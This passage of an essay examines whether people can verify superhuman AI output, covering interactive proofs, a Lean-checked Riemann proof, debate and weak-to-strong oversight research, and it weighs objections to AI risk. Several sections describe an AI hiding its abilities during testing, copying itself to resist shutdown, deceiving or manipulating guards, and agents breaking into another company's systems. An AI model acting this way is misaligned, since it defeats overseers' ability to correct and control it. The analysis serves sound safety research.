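- If the statement is false, no prover of any kind can get the verifier to accept it with a probability above 1/3.

Repeating the procedure and taking the majority result makes both kinds of error as rare as anyone likes.

Building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, Adi Shamir proved in *IP = PSPACE* (1992) that the questions with interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those in the class PSPACE. A computer could answer these questions with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. They include every question in NP, whether the answer is "yes" or "no", and questions that seem far harder, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

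The central trick is to turn a question into a claim about a sum. For example, the formula p(x, y) = 2xy + x + 3 has the values 3, 3, 4 and 6 for the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, so the total is 16. A dishonest prover says it is 17.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 4x + 6, which gives 6 and 10 when x is 0 and 1. Those add up to 16, so the liar has to send a false formula whose values add up to 17, such as 5x + 6.
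2. The verifier picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, for example 37, and puts it in place of x. The liar's formula gives 191, while the true one gives 154. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance that the verifier picks a number where the false formula happens to be right is at most 1 in 101.
3. The liar now has to defend the claim that p(37, 0) + p(37, 1) = 191. The verifier asks for p(37, y) as a formula in y. The true one is 74y + 40, whose two values add up to 154, so the liar must send another false formula. The verifier picks a random y, works out p(37, y) for itself and compares. The liar again escapes with a chance of at most 1 in 101.

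With two variables, the verifier could have added up the four values itself. With 300 variables there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ values, but the verifier needs only 300 rounds of the same kind. Each lie forces the prover to tell another about something simpler, until the verifier can check the last one without help. If the verifier picks its numbers from a range of a billion, a liar's chance of success across all the rounds is below one in three million. Shamir found a way to rewrite every question in PSPACE so that a longer version of this method can handle it.

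The second condition in the definition covers every possible prover, so it limits a superintelligence's chance of passing off a false total as tightly as it limits a fool's. For questions in PSPACE, then, the assessment claim is false in one important sense, because no amount of intelligence lets a machine reliably deceive a careful verifier.

The theorem applies only to questions stated precisely in a language where truth and falsehood have fixed definitions. In the example, the verifier could catch the liar only because it had the formula p and could calculate a value from it. The prover also mustn't be able to foresee or influence the verifier's random choices. Under these conditions, the protection against false claims holds however powerful the prover is, but proving true claims requires a prover powerful enough to answer the verifier's questions. As far as anyone knows, that can take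 an astronomical amount of computing, so a real machine might correctly conclude that a statement is true and still be unable to prove it this way.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, mathematicians had to check an answer that almost certainly none of them could have found. They had a certificate, though it was 17 million lines long. They didn't need interactive proofs because mathematics already has a precise language.

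The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. According to the hypothesis, the function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he had proved the hypothesis with the company's model, Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of similar functions.

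Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an easier counterpart of the hypothesis. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge wrote that he had guided the work to the right starting point but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He was publishing a result he could not have reached alone, and he admitted in a footnote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

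The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A large part of Lean translates what a person or machine writes into very simple steps, and a small part, the kernel, checks whether each step follows the rules of logic. Only the kernel determines what counts as a proof, so people don't have to trust the translator or whoever wrote the proof.

Before such tools, experts could remain unsure about a long proof for years. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* describes the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, that Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed in 1998. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were "99% certain" it was right. Hales then had a computer check every step, which took from 2003 to 2014.

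This time the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean, took one day. On November 21 they certified that "both the statement and the proof" were correct, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Eight days before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions that people should ask about any proof in Lean. Xataka gives the answers for this one:

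- Is the statement the right one? Alpöge used the definition of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. He hadn't written it himself, and it fits on one line.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
- Does it prove exactly that statement? A tool built for this purpose confirmed that it does.
- Does it exploit a fault in Lean? Every kernel that people tried accepted the proof, which assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

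The last question matters because Lean is software and has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The article also answers the worry that one computer is checking another's work. A language model is statistical and can be vague, whereas a kernel only applies fixed rules. According to Mint, two of the checkers have also been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof.

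The checkers guarded against harmful code as well as mistakes. A Lean file is a program, and a program can interfere with the computer that runs it. Mint reports that the community therefore checked an inert copy of the proof, separate from anything malicious that the original files might contain. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of the checks. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* describes one of them, in which the project was rebuilt on a computer with no network connection. The result was identical to the original, which was more than 61.5 billion bytes long. Nobody suggested that Claude had tried to cheat, but the same precautions would have worked against an AI that had tried to.

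### What people read and what they understood

No computer could confirm that the theorem was the famous problem and not merely something similar, so people had to check by reading the statement. In words, Mathlib's statement is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Even one line has to be read carefully. A reader who knows the usual statement might wonder why this one makes an exception for the number 1. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there. That value isn't zero, so the exception makes no difference. The line also relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which relies on other definitions. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project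 that added these definitions, and a formal statement of the hypothesis, to the library.

According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, specialists had already reviewed Mathlib's definition, and the checkers first compared Alpöge's theorem with it. Hindustan Times had expected reviewers to need weeks. They were quick partly because other people had reviewed the definition before anyone had a proof to defend. If Claude had written both the definition and the proof, reviewers would have had more reason to suspect a subtle change in the definition.

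The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by ENTER.CO, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understands it yet. In early December, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026) reported a similar remark by the Fields Medal winner James Maynard, who was "super excited" but found it slightly unsatisfying that the proof had come from AI.

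We may come to understand the proof later. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that a team of mathematicians has already compressed it to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of its original length, though that is still far too long for one person to follow easily. In October, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, including a 49-page proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis. Superinteressante reports that a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he could summarise that proof's argument in half a page.

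In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be not only correct but also something people can grasp and share, because each mathematician can then, in principle, check the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Someone who accepts the hypothesis because several kernels accepted the proof is relying on software and on the people who ran it. This is a fair complaint about what mathematicians wanted from a proof, but the assessment claim is only about whether people can tell that the machine was right, and here they can. Most mathematicians also take specialists' word for long proofs outside their own field, and the kernels are probably more reliable than those specialists.

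Anyone with the files could be practically certain about the zeros of the zeta function, but the certificate did not cover even the length of the proof. Readers had to take Alpöge's word for that. He said in the announcement that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. Three days later he said it had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages.

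The case is still very strong evidence against a general version of the assessment claim. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in perhaps their hardest intellectual work. People judged that work correctly within a day. They could do so because they had a one-line definition of success and a checker that they had spent years building, and few other judgements have either.

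### Weak supervisors and strong students

When people have no exact definition of a right answer, they have to rely on a judge, who may be less capable than the machine being judged. Researchers study this situation by using a weak AI model in place of people and a stronger one in place of the superhuman machine.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI did so in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), when GPT-4 was the company's best model. They first trained a weak model on a task, using correct answers. The weak model then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and a strong model trained on those labels. For comparison, another copy of the strong model trained on the correct answers. The researchers measured the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

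share recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model).

If the weak model gets 60% of the answers right, and the strong model gets 75% when trained on weak labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or half. If the strong model copied all of the weak model's mistakes, the share would be zero.

The strong models usually did better than their supervisors. On language tasks with the largest gap between the two models, they typically recovered about a quarter of it, and nearly 80% when the training method favoured their own confident answers. The strong model could apparently do much of the task already, so the weak labels only had to bring out that ability. But on chess puzzles, strong models with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing, and when the task was to predict which chatbot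 answers people prefer, they usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

These results concern training, and are little evidence of whether the supervisor can tell how well the training went. The weak model couldn't detect that its student had surpassed it. Burns and colleagues knew because they had the correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman machine wouldn't have. A student that confidently disagreed with its supervisor might be correcting a mistake, or might have learned something the supervisor didn't intend. The researchers also warned that a future model could imitate human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's.

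### Debates before a weaker judge

Another method is to have two machines argue against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), based partly on the theory of interactive proofs. They showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

A ledger with a million entries illustrates why an opponent helps. One debater states a total, and the other says it is wrong. The first must then state a subtotal for each half of the ledger. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, so the opponent points to that half, and they divide it again. After 20 rounds they have reached a single entry, which the judge can look up. The judge can therefore find out who was lying without adding up the ledger.

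Judges in experiments have worked with ordinary arguments instead. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about stories they couldn't read. Each question had two possible answers. Two language models that had read the story each defended one answer, and could support it with quotations that a program confirmed were genuine. AI judges were right 48% of the time with no help and 76% after reading debates. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help and 88% after reading debates. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, mainly by having them draft several arguments and keep the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the judges more accurate, which suggests that skilled debaters have some advantage when they defend the correct answer.

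The debaters in this experiment had more information than the judges. They didn't need to be more intelligent, and any of the human judges could have answered the questions by reading the story. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested other kinds of questions in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate again helped weak judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. When nothing was hidden and the judge was a weaker model, as in mathematics or logic problems, debate had mixed results compared with the judge answering alone. It did consistently better than a single adviser randomly assigned to defend the right or the wrong answer. So people who must take advice from a machine that may be lying should want an opponent to argue against it, but there is little evidence that this makes up for a difference in ability.

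*Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes another difficulty, found in debates between people. A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that nobody can find the mistake. The honest debater may be sure there is a mistake but not know where it is. The ledger doesn't have this problem because the honest debater can work out every subtotal. In an argument about physics or politics, there may be no way for either side to check every step.

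### Oversight as a function of the gap

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), estimates how quickly a weaker overseer's chances of success fall as the gap in ability widens. It treats oversight as a game in which a stronger system tries to get something past a weaker one. Each system has one Elo rating for its general ability and another for its role in the game. The role rating stays flat while the system is too weak to play the role at all, then rises in a straight line as general ability increases, and flattens again once the system plays the role as well as anyone can.

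The difference between the two systems' ratings in their roles then gives the overseer's probability of success, just as it gives a chess player's expected score. Suppose each point of general ability adds one point in either role. If the roles are equally difficult, an overseer with 400 points less general ability succeeds about 9% of the time. But the truth may be easier to defend than a lie. If that gives the overseer a 300-point advantage, it succeeds about 36% of the time.

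People could also use a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger one. In the same illustration, each 200-point step has a 64% chance of success, so two in a row succeed about 41% of the time, which is a little better than a single 400-point step. Splitting the gap into more steps makes each step safer but gives the chain more places to fail.

In the debate game, the overseer argues to a judge for the correct answer, and the stronger system argues for an incorrect one. Engels and colleagues fitted the straight lines to results from existing language models and calculated that, with the best number of steps, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time across a general gap of 400 points. A judge choosing between the two answers at random would be right 50% of the time. Oversight would succeed less often across larger gaps.

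The precise figure depends on fitting straight lines to today's models and assuming the trends continue. But it differs greatly from the result for interactive proofs, where the liar's chances stay tiny however clever the liar is, because the verifier does arithmetic and can't be swayed by persuasion. The judge of an ordinary debate has to decide which argument sounds better, which gives the stronger debater an advantage.

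### Where checking runs out

Someone who wants to avoid persuasive arguments could ask a machine only for answers with a precise test, but for many goals nobody can write the test. Suppose a programmer asks for code that returns a list in increasing order, with a formal proof that it does. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order. The programmer can fix this by requiring the output to contain the same items as the input. It is much harder to write down everything that "make the hospital run better" should mean, and a machine that is very good at meeting the test as written will find whatever was left out.

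The test may also come too late. A parliament that has to decide now how to pay for pensions in 2070 can't wait until then to see which adviser was right. It could ask each one for predictions about births, wages and tax receipts over the next five years and trust whoever did best. That would expose an incompetent adviser fairly soon, but a dishonest one could predict accurately until its plan had won the vote, like a selfish applicant to run the eight-year-old's company.

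Some strategies depend on facts that the judge doesn't know, as they do when an agent is strongly uncontainable. A formal proof doesn't have this problem, because everything in it has to follow from axioms that people chose beforehand, but a plan for a new material might rely on a physical effect that nobody has discovered. People could first ask the machine to demonstrate the effect in a small experiment that can do little harm. Once they had confirmed it, that part of the strategy would no longer depend on a fact they didn't know. This is a good policy where it works, but it is slow if the plan relies on a thousand such facts, and some plans, such as cooling the whole planet, have effects that no small experiment can reproduce.

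Judgements of value raise a different problem. Suppose a machine recommends replacing two small hospitals with a large one, which would save 40 more lives a year but add an hour to the journeys of 3,000 elderly patients. Statisticians can test both numbers, but no test will show whether the 40 lives are worth the longer journeys. If there are moral truths that a better mind could discover, people may be unable to confirm that the machine has found them. If what matters depends on what people care about, they have the final say, though they can still be misled about the consequences or about what they would want after thinking longer.

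People can often break a large question into parts and check some of them, as with the hospitals. They could also refuse to act on any of the machine's advice that they couldn't check, but they would then lose whatever part of it was good. How much they would lose depends on how many of the decisions they care about resemble the lower rows of this table.

| Kind of judgement | How people can check it | What the check leaves open |
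|---|---|---|
| The factors of a number | Multiply them | Nothing about the answer itself |
| A theorem with a formal proof | Read the statement and definitions, then run several independent checkers | Why the theorem is true |
| Which player can force a win in a board game of limited length | Question the prover at random in an interactive proof | How to play, and whether a real machine has enough computing power to give the proof |
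| Whether a program meets a specification | Check a formal proof about the code | Whether the specification describes what people want |
| Which of two answers a long text supports | Hear a debate with genuine quotations | Evidence that neither debater mentions |
| The answer to a hard problem with no formal proof | Hear a debate before a weaker judge | Mistakes that neither the judge nor the honest debater can find |
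| A forecast for next month | Wait and score it | Whether the forecaster is as good over longer periods |
| A policy whose results take decades | Score predictions about its early effects | The later effects, and whether the adviser is honest |
| A strategy based on undiscovered facts | Demonstrate each fact in a small, safe experiment | Effects that appear only at full scale |
| A choice between competing values | Check the factual claims, then discuss and decide | Whether the choice is right |

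## Which objections to AI risk deny superhuman intelligence without saying so?

People who can't check a machine's judgements might still hope to stop it once it does something harmful. Many objections to AI risk rely on this hope, and the best known is that we could always switch the machine off. Defenders of the argument for risk often say this objection tacitly denies superhuman intelligence, because it assumes a supposedly superior machine would overlook something that any competent person would think of.

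Chess illustrates when it is fair to accuse critics of denying superhuman intelligence without saying so. Someone who grants that Stockfish plays far better than any human, but plans to beat it with a trap from a beginner's book, is being inconsistent, because the plan works only if Stockfish misses the trap. Asking to start with an extra queen is consistent, because a player can accept that Stockfish has more skill and still doubt that skill will be enough. Planning to unplug the computer is also consistent, because Stockfish is superhuman only at chess.

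Objections to AI risk are harder to sort, but three steps usually do it:

1. Write down the ability that the AI would have to lack for the objection to work.
2. Ask whether the premise gives the AI that ability.
3. If it does, ask whether the objector has an independent reason for thinking that the AI would lack it.

An objection tacitly denies the premise that an AI is superhumanly intelligent if it assumes the AI lacks an ability included in that premise and the objector has no independent reason for the assumption. A reason is independent if someone who accepted the rest of the premise would take it seriously. The argument that chance limits how well anyone can forecast meets this test, but "it's only a computer" doesn't. An objector who has an independent reason is openly denying part of the premise, and other people can discuss whether the reason is good. An objection that doesn't deny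 the AI any of these abilities is compatible with the premise.

Under Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence would greatly exceed people at planning, persuasion, programming and scientific research. The definition doesn't imply that it has a body, money, an internet connection, any particular goal or unlimited ability. A machine could be far more persuasive than any human and still fail to persuade a particular guard, so whether an objector is denying superhuman intelligence depends on how much of an ability they assume the machine lacks.

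### Would people get several chances to stop it?

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct three objections that are common in the press but rare in academic journals. Two don't depend on how capable AI becomes. One is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. The other is that AI endangers humanity only through human failings such as recklessness, so society should work on those. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence of distraction, and they point out that people may have to study the worst scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

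The remaining objection grants, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence is a coherent idea and that a superintelligence might have goals that conflict with ours. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after events had passed several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, whether to give up control of the resources it needs, whether to automate the whole economy, whether to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and whether to shut it down if it becomes a threat.
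3. People have an opportunity to intervene at every checkpoint.
4. They can therefore prevent a catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues assembled this argument from the remarks of several critics. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in *Enlightenment Now* that the simple way to deal with an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one." Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk from AI, though mainly from malicious use. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve people because it would depend on them for energy and computer chips.

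Of the points at which people could intervene, only the decision whether to build a superintelligence comes before it exists. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that proposals for intervening later underestimate what it could do. It would expect an attempt to shut it down, and could prepare by copying itself to many places or by making power grids depend on it. It could also make money on financial markets, sway public opinion, and hack into weapons systems that nobody had given it access to.

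This is a good answer to Schmidt, whose objection assumes a machine that can plan to exterminate humanity but can't plan for the obvious response. It is less convincing about weapons, because being the best hacker doesn't help against a missile that isn't connected to any network. Most of the actions Swoboda and colleagues describe require internet access and flaws in other people's systems. A superintelligence would probably find both, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't guarantee either.

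The argument from checkpoints also has a weakness unrelated to the machine's abilities. A checkpoint helps only if people recognise it as an opportunity to stop, and they could miss several in a row.

Five unreliable checkpoints would be reassuring if they failed independently. If each had an even chance of stopping the machine, all five would fail only once in 32 times. But the last four might all depend on whether the machine has a single ability, such as skill at deceiving people, in which case they would all fail or all hold. The chance of all five failing would then be one in four.

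Pinker's advice not to build the machine is compatible with the premise, because it works however capable the machine would be. The Future of Life Institute demands the same thing in its petition. Swoboda and colleagues find this checkpoint more promising but see two problems. AI systems have developed abilities that nobody predicted, so people may not recognise that they are about to build something dangerous. Competing companies may also refuse to stop. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause, and no leading lab joined.

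These are doubts about people, but the premise makes a superintelligence harder to recognize. If a new system hid its abilities during testing, its developers would believe they still had time to decide whether to build a superintelligence when they had already built one.

### Switching it off and similar plans

Someone who says only that people would switch the machine off is tacitly denying that it has superhuman intelligence, but they can avoid this by adding detail. Suppose the machine needs so much special hardware that it can run in only one building, and engineers can cut the building's power by hand. The machine might foresee the shutdown and still be unable to prevent it, just as a chess master can see a forced checkmate coming. The disagreement is then about hardware and whether the machine could persuade the engineers to leave the power on.

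The objection that we would notice the machine's plans holds only if the machine is bad at hiding them. Hiding plans takes planning and predicting what other people will see, and a machine with superhuman intelligence would have both abilities. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes a scenario from the forecast *AI 2027* in which an AI cures most diseases and ends poverty, people come to believe that they have made it safe, and it then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Pinker is sceptical of such stories, but someone who grants that the machine has superhuman intelligence can't dismiss this one just by saying that people would have seen it coming.

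Tools that examine the activity inside an AI would give the objector an independent reason, because an AI that is good at lying may still be unable to hide that activity. Swoboda and colleagues warn that such tools can produce plausible but misleading interpretations. People also don't always notice what today's systems are doing. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026 only when Hugging Face told the company.

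The objection that the machine needs us for resources is partly sound. A machine that still relied on people to mine copper and repair power lines would be foolish to kill them, however well it could think. This dependence could give people time, and the argument doesn't require the machine to lack any mental ability. But Richards and colleagues go further by comparing humanity with the plants that produce our oxygen. People have a reason to preserve plants, yet they also cut down forests, and farmers grow wheat in order to harvest it.

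Needing human workers wouldn't keep the machine under human control either. The workers would have a veto only if the machine couldn't get their labor by paying, tricking or threatening them. A superhumanly intelligent machine is assumed to have the social skills to do all three, and someone who takes orders by email may never learn that the employer is a machine.

An objector who says only that the machine couldn't persuade its guards is denying it a social skill that the premise grants. Critics who argue that nothing can be much more persuasive than the best humans are openly rejecting the gap claim for persuasion. Someone could also design the guards' job so that persuasion matters less, for example by not giving them a key that the machine could talk them into using.

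"It would explain itself" is different because a superintelligence would be very good at explaining. But it would be just as good at giving false explanations, and an objector who assumes that people would recognize them as false tacitly denies its skill at deception. The objector could instead assume that it wouldn't want to deceive anyone. That is compatible with superhuman intelligence, but it is a claim about the machine's goals that people who worry about AI doubt, so it needs evidence. Even an honest machine could give people only a simplified version of any reasons that were beyond human understanding.

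### Hawking's cat

A more original objection comes from the web developer Maciej Cegłowski, in his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016). He accepts that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level. He says that someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster, but a motorcycle can. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as a person, or sixty thousand times.

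Cegłowski then asks how Stephen Hawking would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but if the cat didn't want to go in, he could do nothing. Cegłowski says the example is fair even though Hawking was disabled, because a new AI would have no body and would also have to talk to people to get what it wanted.

In another version, he gives the same task to Einstein, who could pick the cat up but would have to use force, and the cat would fight hard. Cegłowski adds that in the 1930s the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns mounted on trucks to massacre emus. The emus scattered, and the army failed.

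*Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, answers each point. It argues that an AI with an internet connection doesn't need a body, because it can trade shares, make phone calls, rent computers and hire people. It could pay someone to put a cat in a carrier. People are also much easier to persuade than cats, since they understand language and act on abstract ideas. Even Einstein could get the cat into the carrier without force if he had time to train it with rewards.

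MIRI responds to the emu example by arguing that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now they use traps, poison and birth control.

Hawking fails because he can't lift the cat or make it understand him. The AI could also lack physical strength, since the premise doesn't give it a body. MIRI's answer about hiring people is good, but it depends on somebody giving the AI internet access. In 2016 it was easier to doubt that anyone would do this than it is now, when millions of software developers use AI agents every day.

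Communication is different because understanding people is a mental ability, so the premise of superhuman intelligence includes it. Cegłowski argues that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, there's no guarantee that the machine could "think like a human", any more than we can think like cats. He also openly doubts that a sufficiently smart entity can imitate any less intelligent one. He is limiting the premise rather than tacitly denying it, by suggesting that a mind could be far above us in most ways and still understand us badly.

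His reason is weak, however. An AI can learn about people from the enormous amount they have written, whereas cats leave no writing for us to learn from. A machine that understood people worse than they understand each other would also have a serious gap in an important domain, so it might not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Such a machine may be possible, but its failures wouldn't show what a superintelligence could do.

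The examples of Einstein's cat and the emus are about power. They show that the less intelligent side can win a particular contest through strength, speed or numbers, which is consistent with the premise. In both examples, the more intelligent side didn't badly need to win. Hawking would presumably have got his cat to the vet eventually, with someone's help.

MIRI's claim about repeated encounters is harder to apply to a new AI. After the army failed, Australia could try again because the emus had no way to switch it off. If an AI tried to escape and failed, people might switch it off before it could try again, and they would learn from the attempt. The history of rats is therefore better evidence that intelligence wins in the long run than that an AI would win at once.

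Cegłowski argues that a superintelligence might have no ambition. His example is a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who he says did nothing but smoke cannabis and play *World of Warcraft*. This objection is about goals, so it is compatible with superhuman intelligence. MIRI accepts that developers may be able to build AI with limited aims, but argues that they won't do so by default, because companies profit from systems that solve more problems and a goal to maximise is easier to specify than laziness.

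### Would a superintelligence question a foolish goal?

Cegłowski also suspects that complex minds tend to have complex motives, so that a machine able to discuss Shakespeare would hardly devote itself to making paper clips. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon developed a more careful argument of this kind in 2021. They set out the usual case for risk as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
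2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon argue that "intelligence" changes its meaning between the first two lines of the argument. The first line is about general intelligence, which includes every mental ability that people have. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. But ethical reasoning is one of people's mental abilities, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence would be better at it than we are. It would presumably see that killing everyone to make paper clips is wrong, and then choose a better goal. Müller and Cannon also tried using a single meaning throughout and tentatively concluded that the argument still failed. They don't claim to have shown that AI is safe.

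Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if it is turned off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that killing all humans is bad and that keeping promises is better than breaking them. It seems arbitrary to assume the machine would have the dangerous thoughts but not the moral ones.

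If the argument for AI risk works only when the machine lacks moral insight, then the people who worry about AI are the ones tacitly denying superhuman intelligence, because they take away an ability that the premise gives the machine.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine doesn't have to lack anything. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, since otherwise it wouldn't be one, but it would judge any new goal by its current one. Suppose its goal is to make paper clips, and it expects to make a million if it keeps that goal and a thousand if it switches to protecting ecosystems. It would keep its goal because that produces more paper clips.

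Häggström accepts that a machine's goals could change. In one of his examples, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy the machine and every paper clip it can find unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips. The machine agrees because that leads to more paper clips. This reasoning serves the machine's original goal, and Häggström can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He therefore sees no need for a separate general kind of intelligence and thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both lines of the argument.

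Häggström says that the Go machine could consider the moral thoughts but would reject them as false, because to a machine that cares only about winning at Go, "bad" would mean winning fewer games. This claim seems unnecessarily strong, since the machine could know perfectly well what people mean by "bad". Häggström also gives a better reply, which is that the machine could know this and not care, just as a scholar of religion may know the rules of fasting better than most believers and not fast.

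Müller and Cannon could respond that morality isn't like fasting, because anyone who truly understood that an action was wrong would have a motive not to do it. Häggström accepts that his argument would mostly fail if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them must act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts. He also admits that his argument is slightly circular, because he assumes that an agent can have a stable goal such as making paper clips, which the Tall Order would rule out.

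He concludes that uncertainty about the Tall Order should reduce our estimate of the risk, but not to zero. If someone would otherwise put the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 30% chance that the Tall Order is true and would keep us safe, their estimate should fall to 14%. Even that reduction may be too large. If the true morality required only maximising pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram.

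Müller and Cannon therefore don't deny the premise, openly or tacitly. They read it as including moral understanding that changes the machine's goals, whereas Bostrom and Häggström read it as covering performance alone. Bostrom's wording favours Häggström's reading, since "cognitive performance" in ethics could mean giving excellent answers to moral questions. But the wording doesn't settle whether a mind could give those answers and remain indifferent to them.

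### Critics who reject the premise openly

The computer scientist Cal Newport states his view openly. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he compares Yudkowsky with someone who lectures a bioethics conference on how to build fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus without explaining why anyone will soon be able to clone one. He calls the argument that a slightly superhuman AI would build a smarter one, and so on, a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand", on the grounds that nobody knows how to build the AI that would start the process.

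In a later essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), Newport writes of superintelligent machines that "We don't even know if they're possible". He thinks building them would take many key innovations beyond larger language models. He still expects harm, especially from cyberattacks, because he thinks companies that believe in superintelligence run reckless experiments in pursuit of it.

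In a comment under the earlier essay, a safety researcher who shares Newport's doubts about language models asks him whether superintelligence is impossible or merely far off. The answer matters because distance alone is a poor reason not to prepare, and people plan for retirement decades ahead. The commenter adds that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, it would be sensible to talk about fences. Part of Newport's evidence is also out of date, since he wrote that the best coding models struggled with anything much beyond basic demonstrations, but a critic's argument can be consistent even if its premise is wrong.

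In an October 2026 essay in Prospect, the science writer Philip Ball attacks the way the AI industry frames the discussion. Companies often say they are building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as an average person. Ball says that when someone asks about empathy or emotional intelligence, the companies reply that those don't count. That leaves a collection of measurable, commercially useful abilities, which he calls "utterly arbitrary and scientifically meaningless" as a description of human general intelligence.

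This is a fair complaint about a definition that is presented as general but leaves out whatever is hard to measure. It is a weaker objection to the argument for risk, because a machine that was superhuman at engineering, hacking and strategy would be worrying regardless of whether it felt empathy or what people called it.

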